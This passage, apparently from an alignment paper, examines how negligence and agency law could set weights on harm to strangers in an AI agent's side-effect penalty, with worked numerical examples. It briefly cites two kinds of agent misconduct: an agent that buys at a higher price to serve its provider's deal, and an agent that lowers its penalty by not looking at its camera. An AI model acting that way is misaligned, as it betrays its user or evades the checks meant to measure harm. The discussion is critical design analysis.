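The standard of reasonable care is also vague. Esper and Keating describe a collision between a driver speeding through a yellow light at the top of a hill and another turning across three lanes to reach a petrol station. Sensible people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about who was more at fault. Esper and Keating argue that a judge who decided this as a question of law would be presenting one reasonable answer as the only one. A designer who fixes a number such as 0.4 in the penalty also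 treats one reasonable answer as the only one, and applies it to every case the agent meets.

Prosser cited vagueness as a reason not to have a concept of duty at all. *The Moral of MacPherson* replies that judges disagree about virtually every important legal concept, and that Prosser never explained why duty was worse than the others. This is a good defence of duty in court, where lawyers can argue about it and a jury can reach a verdict on the facts. It helps a designer less, because an agent that needs a numerical penalty can't wait for people to resolve the disagreement.

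The designer can, however, check how much the disagreement matters. Wiring a fence to cripple intruders is unlawful on any serious reading of the law, so the conflicting rules on trespassers don't affect that case. For the floodlights, suppose the designer is unsure whether the thief's coefficient should be 1 or 0.2. The calculation is the same as for the unidentified figure climbing the fence, so the lights should stay on if there is more than a 12.5% chance that 1 is right. The designer still has to judge that chance, but it is easier to defend a claim that it exceeds 12.5% than a claim that the right coefficient is exactly 0.4.

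Counting jurisdictions would be a bad way to estimate that chance. Most American states still have a separate rule for trespassers, but many legislatures kept it so that landowners would know when they could be held liable. That reason applies to courts deciding claims, rather than to an agent deciding how to act.

A developer could also imitate the jury by asking panels of ordinary people to decide a few hundred realistic cases and fitting the coefficients to their answers. Esper and Keating value juries because people with different views have to reach agreement after hearing the evidence. One verdict would not be enough, since Esper and Keating stress that most negligence verdicts depend too closely on their facts to produce a general rule. The panels should also include the people who bear the risks, because a group of site owners might settle on a very low coefficient for trespassers.

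An agent built on a language model could instead be told to "take reasonable care". It could then weigh facts that no formula mentions, such as a thief calling out that he can't see. But the agent would be deciding how much care it owes, and it would have even more of the discretion that Henderson disliked in juries. Verbal instructions seem best for helping the agent recognise unusual situations, while the weight on an injury should stay fixed.

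### Other proposals for using law in alignment

John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that legal rules, standards and methods of interpretation can help AI systems work out what people want but haven't stated. O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that designers should build agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to.

An instruction to obey the law would stop an agent from hacking into a rival's computers. It would give less protection to the passer-by who has collapsed outside the building site, because in most places the agent's operator could lawfully leave them there. Caring coefficients can cover harm that the law permits.

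Riedl and Desai look at a different branch, the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal). They argue that computer science has neglected two of agency law's central concerns, loyalty and third parties. One of their examples describes conduct that would be disloyal in a human agent. A user asks an AI agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it at the higher price because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller.

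Their main concern about third parties is disclosure. A seller dealing with an agent may need to know whom it represents to decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible. Disclosure protects people who knowingly deal with the agent, but it doesn't help the child at the trench, who has never heard of the agent. Negligence law can protect the child because it covers strangers.

Loyalty and care can also conflict. An agent completely loyal to the site's operator would save as much money on electricity as it could. Riedl and Desai accept that a principal's authority never overrides the law, which prevents the worst results. But a caring coefficient for strangers makes the agent give up some of its principal's money even where the law does not require it, so the operator should know about the coefficient before buying the agent.

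In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for technical ways to meet it, rather than imposing rules for people directly on software. One way is to control the agent through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a fence's control system could have no command for a dangerous voltage. This enforces the ban on spring guns more reliably than a large penalty, because the agent can't decide that the money saved is worth the penalty. But it can't replace a penalty when a useful command, such as switching off a light, is dangerous only on some nights.

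Ramakrishnan warns more broadly about relying on liability because he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. This resembles the problem of the agent that scores better by not looking at its camera. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check the companies' work before anyone gets hurt. A developer following his advice would investigate who is at risk from the agent even if the findings could later help someone sue.

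### Counting everyone equally

The main alternative to a legal list is to count everyone's welfare equally. This is much simpler, because the agent doesn't have to decide whether the person on the fence is a thief. Nobody loses protection because a designer forgot about them, either. Equal counting also has a strong moral basis. Esper and Keating argue that a universal duty of care expresses the equal value of every citizen's life. They object to rules that let one person's property outweigh another's safety, because no rational person would put property ahead of their own life.

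A side-effect penalty that counts everyone equally still needs a rule for who counts. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the penalty should protect a fox in a trench as well as a thief. Negligence law offers little help with that decision because its claimants are mostly people and companies.

A more serious objection is the philosopher John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, which appears in *The Moral of MacPherson*. Adding up everyone's welfare lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, as if they were the same person. Suppose the agent can reopen a road early, which would benefit 1,000 motorists by 1 unit each but expose one worker to an expected loss of 500 units. An agent that simply totals welfare would reopen the road. The losses-only formula avoids that result because the motorists' gains can't offset the worker's loss.

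Equal counting also leaves out what the agent has agreed to do. Suppose an agent has agreed to look after a patient, who would face an expected loss of 40 units if the agent left for an hour. Two strangers nearby would each gain 30 from its help. An agent that totals everyone's welfare would break its agreement and leave, because the strangers' combined gain of 60 exceeds the patient's loss of 40.

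The designer can fix this without weighting the patient's welfare above anyone else's. Everyone gets a coefficient of 1, but harm to the patient is measured from a required level of safety and harm to the strangers from the no-rescue baseline. Leaving the patient then carries a penalty of 40 units. If the agent also receives a reward of 0.2 for each unit by which it helps strangers, helping these two brings a reward of only 12, so it stays. If one of the strangers would otherwise die, a loss of 30,000 units, saving that life brings a reward of 6,000, so the agent goes.

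Equal coefficients are therefore compatible with different obligations. The patient and the strangers have the same weight, but the agent owes the patient more because it took on the patient's care. This approach follows the law where the law's reasons concern conduct. It does not give trespassers a lower weight, because the main remaining reason for doing so is the burden of precautions, which the agent has already counted.

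Someone who thinks a burglar has forfeited part of his claim to other people's care will still object to giving him a coefficient of 1. Case law does not settle this moral disagreement. But anyone who wants a lower coefficient should have to defend it as a judgment about the burglar, not with reasons that courts adopted to manage lawsuits.
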